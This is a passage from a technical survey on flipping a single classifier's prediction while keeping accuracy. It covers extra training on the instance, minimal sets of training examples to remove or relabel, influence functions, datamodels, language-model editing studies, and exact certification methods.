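
Reingold and colleagues say the method flips roughly 80% of test reviews at an accuracy of about 88%. The 80% evidently refers to the first four rows, which add up to 77.8%. They don't say how many of the remaining reviews eventually flipped. They also don't give the network's accuracy before the extra training, so the best guide to it is the 90.2% after fewer than five steps. Accuracy falls by 3.3 points, or about 11 reviews, between that row and the last.

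The network offers a better trade-off than the SVM. Flipping the hardest fifth of the reviews lowered accuracy about as much as going from 72% to 91% did with the SVM, and most other reviews could be flipped with a loss of less than two points. But the network started from a higher accuracy, and nobody ran both procedures on the same model, so part of the difference may be due to the models.

Someone who has only the model can flip the prediction on x, but they need labelled examples to check that g is about as accurate as f.

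### How a step on x reaches other inputs

A logistic model, the simplest relative of a neural network, shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. It computes a score w·x and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) that the label is positive. Suppose f labels x positive and we train towards the negative label. The loss is −log(1 − p), its gradient is p times x, and one step with learning rate η changes the weights from w to

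w − ηp·x.

The score of x therefore falls by ηp(x·x), and the score of any other input z falls by ηp(x·z). If we scale all reviews to length 1, x·x is 1, and x·z measures how similar the two reviews are, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and x starts with a score of 1, which is a probability of 73%. The first step lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.37. Two other reviews each start with a score of 0.3, and their similarities to x are 0.4 and 0.1.

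| After step | Score of x | Review with similarity 0.4 | Review with similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.18 |

The label of x flips at the fourth step. The label of the more similar review flips at the third step, although nobody wanted to change it, and the less similar review keeps its label.

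An accidental flip doesn't always cause an error. The similar review started with a probability of 57%. If such probabilities are accurate, the original label had a 57% chance of being right and the new one has a 43% chance, so the flip adds about 0.15 errors on average. Accidental flips mostly happen to inputs near the threshold, where the model was only slightly better than chance, which helps to explain why accuracy falls so slowly.

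Flipping a prediction lowers accuracy more when f is more confident in it. If x starts with a score of 3 (a probability of 95%), the flip takes eight steps. By then, the score of a review with a similarity of 0.4 to x has fallen by 1.24, enough to flip any such review whose probability was below 78%. These flips are more often mistakes than those that happen when fewer steps are needed. In the experiment, accuracy also fell as the number of steps rose.

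In a neural network, the right measure of similarity is how similarly two inputs' scores respond to changes in the weights, rather than word overlap. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive that a training step on one input changes the log-probabilities for another by approximately the learning rate times three factors. The first depends on the model's current prediction for the other input. The second is this measure of similarity. The third is the gap between the current prediction for the trained input and its new label. In the logistic model, the second factor is x·z and the third is p.

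Ren and Sutherland illustrate the rule with handwritten digits. A training step that teaches a network to label one image "4" raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4s and for 9s that look like the trained image. It hardly affects digits that look different. Flipping one 9 to "4" should therefore cause new errors mostly among similar 9s.

Their analysis is also relevant to problems with more than two labels, where one can flip x either by training towards a particular new label or by training away from f's label. With two labels, these are equivalent. With more, training away from a label moves most of its probability to whichever other label was already the most likely. So g will usually predict f's second most likely label, and anyone who wants g to predict a different one has to train towards it.

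### The income data

Reingold and colleagues repeated both experiments on the census records from Hawaii. The SVM results look nothing like those for the reviews.

| Training examples kept | Predictions flipped | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| 6,185 | 98.7% | 77.1% |
| 3,201 | 99.2% | 76.7% |
| 1,601 | 99.5% | 76.0% |
| 801 | 99.6% | 75.6% |
| 401 | 99.9% | 73.4% |

On the income data, adding one example to the full training set flipped the model's prediction for that example 98.7% of the time, so there was no need to shrink the data. The paper does not explain why this result differs from the one on the reviews. The least squares argument implies that flips should be harder on the income data, because it has nearly five times as many training examples and far fewer features than a set of reviews has words, so the average leverage should be much lower.

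The training algorithm may have stopped before it found the best weights, which can happen when features have very different scales, such as age in years and occupation as a code number. An example that the algorithm processed late could then have a disproportionately large effect on the model. Rescaling the features and training for longer would test this. Until someone does, the 98.7% is weak evidence that one example can usually flip its own label in a large dataset.

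The network gave more familiar results.

| Steps until the label changed | Share of test set | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 24.8% | 76.3% |
| 5–10 | 22.6% | 75.3% |
| 10–15 | 14.9% | 74.1% |
| 15–20 | 9.8% | 72.6% |
| More than 20 | 21.7% | 71.3% |

On the census data, about 72% of predictions flipped within 20 steps. The shares add up to only 93.8%, perhaps because the other 6.2% of predictions never flipped. Accuracy fell by five points from the first row to the last, compared with 3.3 on the reviews. We would expect a larger loss with fewer features, because the features of two people in a census are more alike than those of two reviews with different vocabularies, so a step on one changes the score of the other more. The step counts can't be compared between datasets because they depend on the learning rate, and Reingold and colleagues looked for one that flipped labels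 without losing too much accuracy.

### How far one example spreads in larger models

These experiments used a linear model and a small network. Most of the evidence on larger models comes from research on language models, which usually aims to add or correct a fact without changing anything else. This is similar to local disagreement, except that the model learns a new answer to one prompt instead of a new label for x.

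The similarity rule broadly holds in language models. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on 1,320 mostly strange texts, each in a separate experiment (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. Its answers to prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, changed much less. Presenting a text three times, with 20 batches of other training data between presentations, was enough to produce the effect.

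The effect on other prompts was strong when the model had originally given the text's key word a probability below about one in a thousand, and weak otherwise. This resembles the logistic example, where a flip disturbs other inputs more if f was confident about x, but the explanation may be different. In PaLM-2, the effect increased with how well the model had memorised the text. In Llama and Gemma it did not, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

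Changing a model's answer to one prompt can also change its answers to similarly worded prompts that ask for something else. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, edited facts in Llama-3-8B and then asked it about unrelated ones. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Both rates are high partly because they were measured after 2,000 edits in a row, so only the difference between them is informative about a single flip.

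The choice of test prompts affects how harmless an edit appears. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT2-XL over 99% of the new facts on each of two benchmarks. Its score for leaving unrelated answers intact was 97.9 out of 100 on ZsRE but 77.6 on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues note that CounterFact's unrelated prompts share some wording with the edits. A test set drawn at random may contain few inputs close to x, in which case overall accuracy will hardly fall even if the edit damages predictions around x.

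Training on one example sometimes changes a model's behaviour far beyond that example's subject. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single arithmetic problem about the price of a phone call, with a necessary figure missing. The training moved each model towards the answers it gave when prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. On 744 test questions from mathematics, history and science, the 4-billion-parameter model's success on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, about the same loss as for the hotel reviews whose predictions were hardest to flip.

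Training spread a general habit of abstaining only when the example called for it. When Li and Gu restored the missing figure and trained on the otherwise identical problem, overall accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 66.9% before training. Someone flipping one answer in such a model might therefore change a general tendency without noticing, particularly if the test set contains few questions where that tendency matters.

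Some changes also harm the model's other predictions far more than others. *KnowledgeDebugger (2026)* tests ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a model's weights. An edit that placed Sri Lanka south of Australia left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, almost unchanged. An edit that placed China in Antarctica raised it 50-fold. ROME is known to fail in this way when the subject of the fact is a single token (the unit in which the model processes text) at the start of the prompt. High average accuracy over many flips therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular g is accurate, so each g needs its own test.

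Researchers have found ways to limit the spread. Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM-2, this cut the effect on other prompts by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues compared edits to different parts of three language models. The models could learn the new facts through training almost any part, but changing only one weight matrix in one of the later layers did the least harm to general abilities. Both methods would be easy to add to the second procedure, although the experiments involved facts, not classifications.

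Yang, Tang and colleagues also show why each flip should start from the original f. They taught LLaMA-3-8B 1,000 facts one at a time, training on each until the model had learned it. By the end, the model gave the new answer for only 75.3% of them, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts instead raised this to 99.7% and preserved more of the model's general abilities. Local disagreement needs only one flip per model, so the damage doesn't accumulate as long as each flip starts from f rather than from the previous instance's g.

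When x appears in training also matters. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained pairs of small GPT-2 models that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one text in a batch of 256 differed. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a given passage predicted it measurably better than models that had not. By the end of training, the difference was too small to detect. So adding x to the training data once, early on, would be a poor way to flip a prediction in such a model. The first procedure can work for an SVM because an SVM trained to completion gives the same result whatever the order of its examples. The second procedure trains on x last, so no later data can undo the change.

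In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted from theory that one example's influence on another can even reverse during training, and they confirmed this in a toy model. Ren and Sutherland assume that relative influence stays fairly stable. This assumption is safer over the 20 or so steps that most flips take than over a whole training run, so similarities measured in the finished f should give a fair idea of which other predictions are at risk.

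## How small a change to the training data is enough?

Reingold and colleagues flipped predictions by training on the chosen instance x with its label reversed. It is harder to flip the prediction by changing only f's original training examples, without adding x. The minimal flipping set for x is the smallest set of training examples whose removal or relabelling flips the prediction on x. On five text datasets, researchers found sets averaging about 1% to 4% of the training data, although for one dataset they found a set for only about a tenth of the predictions. In a standard ten-class image task, removing about 0.5% of the training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of a sample of test images. None of these studies measured the model's overall accuracy after the change, so none established that the new model was a dissenting model in the full sense.

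Testing every possible set of training examples to remove is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days, even at a millionth of a second per set. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of each removal and retrain only to check the result.

### Estimating the effect of one removal

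Yang, Jain and Wallace used influence functions, which estimate how removing or reweighting a training example changes a model, without retraining it. The method suits models whose parameters θ minimise a smooth, bowl-shaped function such as

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Here zᵢ is a training example with its label, N is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ sets the penalty on large weights. At the trained parameters θ̂, the gradient of R is zero. If we give example zᵢ a small extra weight ε, the parameters move to a point where

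∇R(θ) + ε∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it measures how sharply R curves in each direction. Removing zᵢ takes its weight from 1/N to zero, so ε is −1/N and the parameters change by about (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient of the predicted probability f(x) gives the estimated change in the prediction:

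Δf(x) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

All the text classifiers in the study were logistic regressions, for which the formula becomes

Δf(x) ≈ (1/N) × p(1 − p) × (pᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

Here p is the probability the model gives x, pᵢ is the probability it gives the training example, and yᵢ is the example's label, 0 or 1. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every training example. The next factor is the model's error on the example, and the last measures how similar the example is to x. The examples that most strongly support the prediction are therefore similar to x, have the label that f gives x, and still have fairly large errors.

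### Adding up the estimates

The simpler of the study's two algorithms is greedy:

1. Estimate Δf(x) for every training example.
2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal moves the prediction furthest towards the other label come first.
3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until the original probability plus the sum crosses the decision threshold.
4. Return the examples used so far. If the list runs out first, the search has failed.

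The iterative version starts with the set the greedy algorithm returns. It adjusts the parameters as if those examples were gone, recalculates their influence at the new parameters, and looks for a smaller set among them that would be enough. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

Yang, Jain and Wallace checked a set by removing it from the training data and retraining the model. In the table, set sizes are averages over the test instances for which the search returned a set, and percentages are of all test instances. Bag-of-words features record which words a text contains, while BERT features come from a pretrained language model.

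| Task (training examples) | Features | Set size, greedy | Set size, iterative | Set found | Flip confirmed, greedy | Flip confirmed, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (6,920) | Bag-of-words | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| | BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Essays (11,678) | Bag-of-words | 352 | 134 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| | BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions (9,025) | Bag-of-words | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
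| | BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Hate speech (9,632) | Bag-of-words | 808 | 415 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| | BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Tweets (18,000) | Bag-of-words | 345 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| | BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

Yang, Jain and Wallace write that removing a set almost always flips the prediction. This holds for most of the bag-of-words classifiers, but about a quarter of the iterative algorithm's sets failed for tweets with BERT features. They prefer the iterative algorithm because its average set was 31% to 72% smaller than the greedy algorithm's. But the greedy sets flipped the prediction at least as often in every row, so someone who only needs a flip would do better with the greedy algorithm.

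Many sets are much smaller than the averages, and some contain a single example. One test review praised a film that rose above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the model wrongly labelled the review negative. Removing one negative training review, "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", reversed the prediction. The two reviews share the words "sex" and "drugs" but express opposite opinions.

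The search may be part of the reason the essays look so robust. The essay grader was right 97% of the time and only 10% of the essays belonged to the top class, so it was probably very confident about most of them. For confident predictions, the estimate greatly underestimates how far the probability will fall, because it assumes the slope stays the same when it actually gets steeper on the way to 0.5. The table compares how far the model's score (the log-odds) would have to fall.

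| Starting probability | Fall in score needed, straight-line estimate | Fall in score actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 4.44 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 4.60 |

At a probability of 0.99, the search requires more than ten times the change needed to flip the prediction, and it may run out of training examples before reaching that total. Adding up changes in the score instead of the probability would avoid this overestimate. The same overestimate probably explains why the greedy sets are so reliable, since they are often larger than necessary. The iterative algorithm recalculates the slope near the threshold, where it is steeper, which removes much of this safety margin.

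### Relabelling instead of removing

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, applied the greedy method to changes of label. Relabelling an example takes away its old loss and adds the loss for the opposite label. In a logistic regression, the gradients of these two losses differ by exactly xᵢ, so the estimated effect is

Δf(x) ≈ (1/N) × p(1 − p) × (yᵢ′ − yᵢ) × xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ,

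where yᵢ′ is the new label. The only difference from the removal formula is that the model's error on the example, which is always smaller than 1, has become a full 1 or −1. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 90%, its error is 0.1, and relabelling the example has ten times the estimated effect of removing it. The model has almost nothing more to learn from an example it already fits, so losing it matters little, but the same example with the opposite label is a large error that training will try to correct.

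The sets are accordingly much smaller. These are averages over a random selection of test instances.

| Dataset | Removal, greedy | Removal, iterative | Relabelling | Relabelling, share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 965 | 440 | 67 | 0.3% |
| Film reviews | 713 | 637 | 139 | 2.0% |
| Hate speech | 769 | 412 | 49 | 0.5% |

The greedy removal sets for film reviews averaged 713 here, but in the earlier study of the same dataset they averaged 247 or 484, depending on the features. The size of a flipping set evidently depends a good deal on the model's setup and on which test instances are averaged.

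Yang, Xu and Yu's retraining results do not support the claim in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction".

| Dataset | Features | Set found | Flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | Tabular | 61% | 49% |
| Film reviews | Bag-of-words | 100% | 72% |
| | BERT | 100% | 73% |
| Essays | Bag-of-words | 77% | 40% |
| | BERT | 76% | 39% |
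| Hate speech | Bag-of-words | 99% | 87% |
| | BERT | 99% | 86% |
| Tweets | Bag-of-words | 100% | 75% |
| | BERT | 100% | 68% |

Retraining confirmed a flip for between 39% and 87% of test instances. For the loans and the essays, the search often returned no set, and about half of the sets it returned for essays failed to flip the prediction. The average set for film reviews was 2.0% of the training data, so some must have been larger. A later heading uses "usually" instead of "always", which is right for most of the datasets but not for essays or loans.

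Relabelling sets fail more often than removal sets, probably because the estimate is less likely to understate their effect. Removing examples also removes the curvature they contributed to H. The remaining data constrain the weights less, so the prediction usually moves further than the estimate, which uses the old H. Relabelled examples stay in the data, so relabelling doesn't produce this extra movement. Contradictory labels may also make the model less confident, which increases the curvature and makes the weights harder to move.

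### Neural networks and datamodels

The derivation above assumes that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and two runs on the same data can end at different ones. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, therefore measured the effect of training examples by experiment. A datamodel is a simple function that takes the list of examples a network trained on and predicts how the network will do on one chosen input. They used the following procedure to build datamodels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

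1. Train 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images.
2. Record each network's margin on the test image x. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any wrong class, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin by adding up one weight for each training image present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

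The weight of a training image is then the estimated fall in the margin when that image is missing. The same set of networks can be used for every test image. Even so, at 17 seconds of training per network, the experiment would take about two months on one GPU. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over repeated training runs.

Ilyas and colleagues then looked for small flipping sets for 300 random test images. They removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks after each removal. They used the average margins to estimate how many images they had to remove for the margin to reach zero. When they removed that number and retrained, only 67% of the test images were misclassified on average. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, so they added 20% to every estimate.

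By these estimates, removing 250 or fewer training images is enough to flip the prediction for about half of the test images, taken one at a time, and removing fewer than 40 is enough for a fifth of them. Ilyas and colleagues give 250 images as 0.4% of the training set, but it is 0.5%. Their introduction says that fewer than 200 are enough for half of the test images, and 200 is 0.4%. The lower figure may date from before they added the 20%, since adding 20% to 200 gives 240.

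These numbers are based on the average margin of 20 networks, so an image can count as flipped even if some of the networks still classify it correctly. Any of the nine wrong classes counts. The networks were 93% accurate and the 300 images were chosen at random, so a few may have been misclassified before any training examples were removed.

Relabelling again required changing far fewer images. For half of the test images, giving 35 well-chosen training images the most plausible wrong label was enough to flip the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues point out that if removing a few images causes an error, those images were necessary for the correct prediction, whereas mislabelled images can outweigh the correct ones even when hundreds of images support the right answer.

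How robust a prediction seems depends heavily on the search method. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their search with several ways of ranking the training images that take less computation, including influence functions applied to the network's last layer. The best of these needed more than 600 removals to get a fifth of the test images misclassified, compared with 40 for datamodels. A weak search can therefore make predictions look at least 15 times harder to flip than they are.

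### Cheaper methods since then

Few people can train 300,000 networks to study one prediction, so more recent methods work from a single trained network. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) compared several of them by removing examples and retraining. Two were already established: Kroninfluence, an influence function with an approximation of H that takes less compute, and TRAK, which treats the network as a logistic regression on compressed gradients. The paper's own method selects the examples whose removal would leave the model most uncertain about x. It approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and this variance doesn't depend on the training labels.

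They took 100 correctly classified test images each from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, and 50 correctly classified examples from RTE, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each one, they used every method to select a fixed number of training examples with the same label, removed them, and trained a new network on the rest. They removed 200 to 1,200 examples for CIFAR-10, 50 to 300 for Fashion-MNIST and 20 to 120 for RTE. They kept the initial weights and the order of the data the same, so that chance differences in training would not be mistaken for effects of the removal.

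The new method caused clearly more errors than the others on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its lead over TRAK was small, and on RTE, where the model was BERT, Kroninfluence did better when few examples were removed. It is perhaps surprising that a method that ignores the labels does so well. Tailor and colleagues suggest that removing only examples with the same label as the test example may help it. This seems likely, because when all the removed examples are from the correct class, making the model less certain also makes it more likely to be wrong.

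The protocol somewhat overstates how well all of the methods work. Each result came from one retraining run rather than an average of 20, and a test example misclassified at one set size counted as misclassified at every larger size, even if the prediction had changed by chance. Because the set sizes increased in fixed steps, the experiment can rank the methods but doesn't find the smallest set that changes any given prediction.

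### Why greedy selection misses small sets

The greedy algorithm estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member alone. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can go wrong even in linear regression, where the effects can be calculated exactly, and identified three separate problems.

The influence function underestimates the effect of some examples more than others. The true effect of removing example i is the estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are. An unusual example may therefore have a smaller estimated effect than an ordinary one but a larger true effect.

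Similar examples also stand in for each other. While one of them remains in the data, removing the other does little. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, then removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This is always more than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Suppose that a prediction has to move by 0.5 to flip, and compare two pairs of training examples.

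| Pair | Influence estimate for each | True effect of removing one | True effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with leverage 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Two unrelated examples with leverage near 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Removing the two copies flips the prediction. The greedy algorithm ranks them behind the unrelated examples, so it returns a set of five if enough of those have an effect of 0.12. Correcting each estimate for leverage doesn't help, because 0.10 is still less than 0.12.

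Conversely, two examples may each move the prediction in the desired direction when removed alone, but move it less when removed together than one of them does alone. The greedy algorithm would include both.

One improvement is to remove one example, refit the model, recalculate every influence and then choose the next. Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive method with one-pass selection in a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. In all three, the adaptive method shifted the prediction more on average at every set size. It can still fail because it never puts a removed example back. In the case above, it would start by removing one of the unrelated examples and could not then find the best pair. The iterative algorithm of Yang, Jain and Wallace only looks for smaller sets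 inside the first greedy set, so it can't recover an example that the first pass left out.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for the interaction between each pair of examples and chooses each new example by what it contributes to those already selected. The search is still greedy, and it selects data to add to a training set, but the same interaction term could be used to choose which examples to remove.

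For regression with a single input variable, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to identify the best set exactly. When the variables are centred so that the line passes through the origin, removing a set S lowers the slope by

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the examples that remain),

where rᵢ is the gap between an example's actual and fitted values. An example can matter because it adds to the top of the fraction or because its removal shrinks the bottom. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible value of the fraction, gives each example the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², and takes the k examples with the highest scores. It then calculates the fraction for that set, uses the result as the new η, and repeats until the set stops changing. In their tests this took six rounds at most, and choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than a fifth of a second.

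A reanalysis of seven trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households, compared greedy selection with exact answers. Here a flip means that the estimated average effect of the loans changes sign. Removing one observation was enough in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven, the smallest of which had 961 observations. An adaptive greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change in the estimate but often chose different observations from the best set. The best set of one size was frequently not contained in the best set of the next, and in a trial from Mongolia this left the greedy search well short of the best result over a long range of set sizes.

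Some predictions are harder to move. In another test, Konrad and Kuschnig used a one-variable regression on 5,749 pairs of sentences to predict how similar their meanings were. One pair had a predicted similarity of 0.58, and pushing the prediction above 1 required removing at least 4,211 of the other pairs. The regression estimated only one slope from thousands of examples, so no small group of them had much effect on this pair's prediction.

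### Is the new model still accurate?

Local disagreement requires the new model to be about as accurate as f, but none of the methods in this section do, and none of the studies checked the new model's accuracy afterwards. Yang, Jain and Wallace report only the accuracy of their original classifiers. Yang, Xu and Yu also report accuracy after adding random label errors, but not after relabelling a flipping set. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy for networks trained on random subsets. Tailor and colleagues tested each retrained network only on the example they wanted to flip. Hu and colleagues measured only how far the target moved, as did Konrad and Kuschnig.

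Some evidence suggests that most of these models remained accurate. CIFAR-10 networks trained on a random three quarters of the data scored 91.8%, compared with 93.0% for the full set, so losing 0.5% of the images at random would barely affect accuracy. In Yang, Xu and Yu's experiment, accuracy did not fall noticeably until about 30% of the labels were wrong. However, a flipping set consists largely of examples that resemble x rather than random ones, so a random test set may miss most of the damage, as with edits to language models.

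Another experiment in *Datamodels* comes closest to a direct check. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of training images that tended to influence the same test images. Those test images' margins changed a great deal, while the average margin across the test set barely moved. This is encouraging, but the groups were not chosen to flip any prediction, and the result is about average margin rather than accuracy.

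Checking whether a flip preserves test accuracy would be easy, because anyone who confirms the flip has already retrained the model, and running it on the rest of the test set takes little extra time. Influence functions could also screen candidate sets of training points before retraining, since the formula that estimates the change in one prediction also estimates the change in the loss on any other labelled example. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) uses influence functions to choose training data that improve test accuracy, and contrasts this with flipping methods, which concentrate on a single test point. A search for local disagreement would need to consider both the chosen prediction and accuracy on the whole test set.

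### Does a small set mean a fragile prediction?

A prediction seems less trustworthy if removing a few training examples reverses it. The model's own probability also measures confidence, and Yang, Jain and Wallace found that predictions close to the threshold tend to have smaller flipping sets. But they also found many predictions with moderate or high confidence that removing a small set could flip, and Yang, Xu and Yu found the same when relabelling examples instead of removing them.

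The size of the flipping set depends on how the support for a prediction is distributed across the training data, as well as on the predicted probability. Suppose that two reviews both have a probability of 0.8, so that each needs a fall of 0.3. If the first is supported by a handful of training reviews that contribute 0.05 each, removing six is enough. If the second is supported by thousands of reviews that contribute 0.001 each, it takes 300. The link between probability and set size is also partly an artefact of the search, since the straight-line estimate exaggerates the number of removals for confident predictions.

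The size of the relabelling set can reveal problems in the data that accuracy does not. When Yang, Xu and Yu reversed a growing share of the training labels at random, the average relabelling set shrank clearly as the share rose from 0% to 30%, while accuracy stayed almost level. The sets grew again beyond 50%, which makes sense because a dataset with 90% of its labels reversed is as consistent as one with 10% reversed, but with the classes swapped.

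They also found that classifiers with BERT features usually needed larger relabelling sets than bag-of-words classifiers for the same test instances, and took this as a sign that BERT is more robust. The comparison is partly confounded because the two classifiers had different regularisation settings on three of the four text datasets, and the penalty on large weights affects how much any example can move a prediction.

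Yang, Jain and Wallace say they did not evaluate whether predictions with small flipping sets are wrong more often. They also warn that several sets may flip the same prediction, and that the set may depend on the random seed if training involves randomness. A large set is even harder to interpret, because a greedy search that returns 500 examples, or none, may have missed a set of five. A confirmed flip proves only that a set of that size is enough. Ruling out a smaller set requires an exact method, and these exist only for certain models. For example, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses sorting to find the minimum number of label changes for one type of support vector machine.

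## Can it be proved that a prediction will not flip?

Researchers can prove that a prediction will not flip for some models, if they limit what may vary. Without a limit, a flip is always possible, because anyone can copy f and add a rule that reverses its label on x. A failed search does not prove that a prediction cannot flip, because the search may have missed a model that flips it. On the COMPAS data, ordinary training found conflicting predictions for 10% of defendants, while the exact method of Marx and colleagues found them for 44%.

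There are four kinds of guarantee.

| What may vary | What stays fixed | What the guarantee establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a linear classifier | The training data | No linear classifier within a stated error tolerance contradicts f on x |
| The choice of model within a class | The training data | With high probability, the best model in the class agrees with f on x |
| Up to k training labels | The training inputs, and linear regression as the method | No choice of k labels flips the prediction |
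| Up to k whole training examples | The training method, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data | No choice of k changes flips the prediction |

The guarantees for fixed data take accuracy into account, as local disagreement does, but those for changed data cover every model that k changes could produce, however inaccurate. This is stricter than local disagreement requires, so when a prediction lacks such a guarantee, the only models that flip it may be much less accurate than f.

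### Every linear classifier on the same data

For a given x, Marx and colleagues look for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts f on it. If even that classifier makes too many errors, no linear classifier solves local disagreement for x. They write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. With labels of +1 and −1, its main parts are:

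minimise Σ lᵢ, subject to

- M lᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) for every training example i,
- −f(x)(w·x) ≥ γ,
- Σ |wⱼ| = 1, and every lᵢ is 0 or 1.

Each lᵢ records whether the new classifier gets example i wrong. If the score w·xᵢ has the wrong sign, the right-hand side of the first constraint is positive, which forces lᵢ to be 1. M is a number large enough that lᵢ = 1 always satisfies the constraint, and γ is a tiny margin such as 0.0001. The second constraint makes the classifier give x the opposite label from f. The third fixes the scale of the weights, since doubling all of them doesn't change any label.

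The solver tracks the fewest errors achieved so far and a lower limit on the errors any solution must make. Suppose f makes 300 errors on 1,000 training examples and we allow ten more, or 310 in total. A lower limit of 311 proves that no linear classifier within the tolerance flips x. If the solver instead finds a contradicting classifier with 308 errors, that proves such a classifier exists. If it runs out of time with a best classifier at 315 errors and a lower limit of 304, we don't know whether one exists within the tolerance.

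At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight recidivism datasets. For the other 47% to 96% of people, no linear classifier within the tolerance flips the prediction. On COMPAS, this was true of 56% of defendants. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants had a prediction that could flip, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

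Some of these shares may be too low, because any case the solver left undecided does not count as a flip. Marx and colleagues allowed six hours of computing for all the people in a dataset, and the largest dataset has about 92,000 training records, which leaves about a quarter of a second for each. The solver saves some time because many records have identical features and so share an answer, and because a classifier found for one person gives it a head start on the next, but it may still have run out of time on some cases.

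The proof uses training error, while local disagreement is defined by test error. For models this simple the two are close, differing by less than one percentage point for the COMPAS baseline. It matters more that the proof covers only linear classifiers, because an equally accurate neural network might still flip a prediction that no linear classifier can.

Many models output a probability, and two models can give the same label with very different probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, therefore define the viable prediction range of x as the range from the lowest to the highest probability that any model within the tolerance gives it. They illustrate it with two logistic regressions on 400 artificial data points. The models have almost the same loss, 0.41 and 0.42, but one predicts a risk of 9.3% for a particular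 point and the other predicts 40.0%. Counting flips would miss this difference because the two models assign the same labels.

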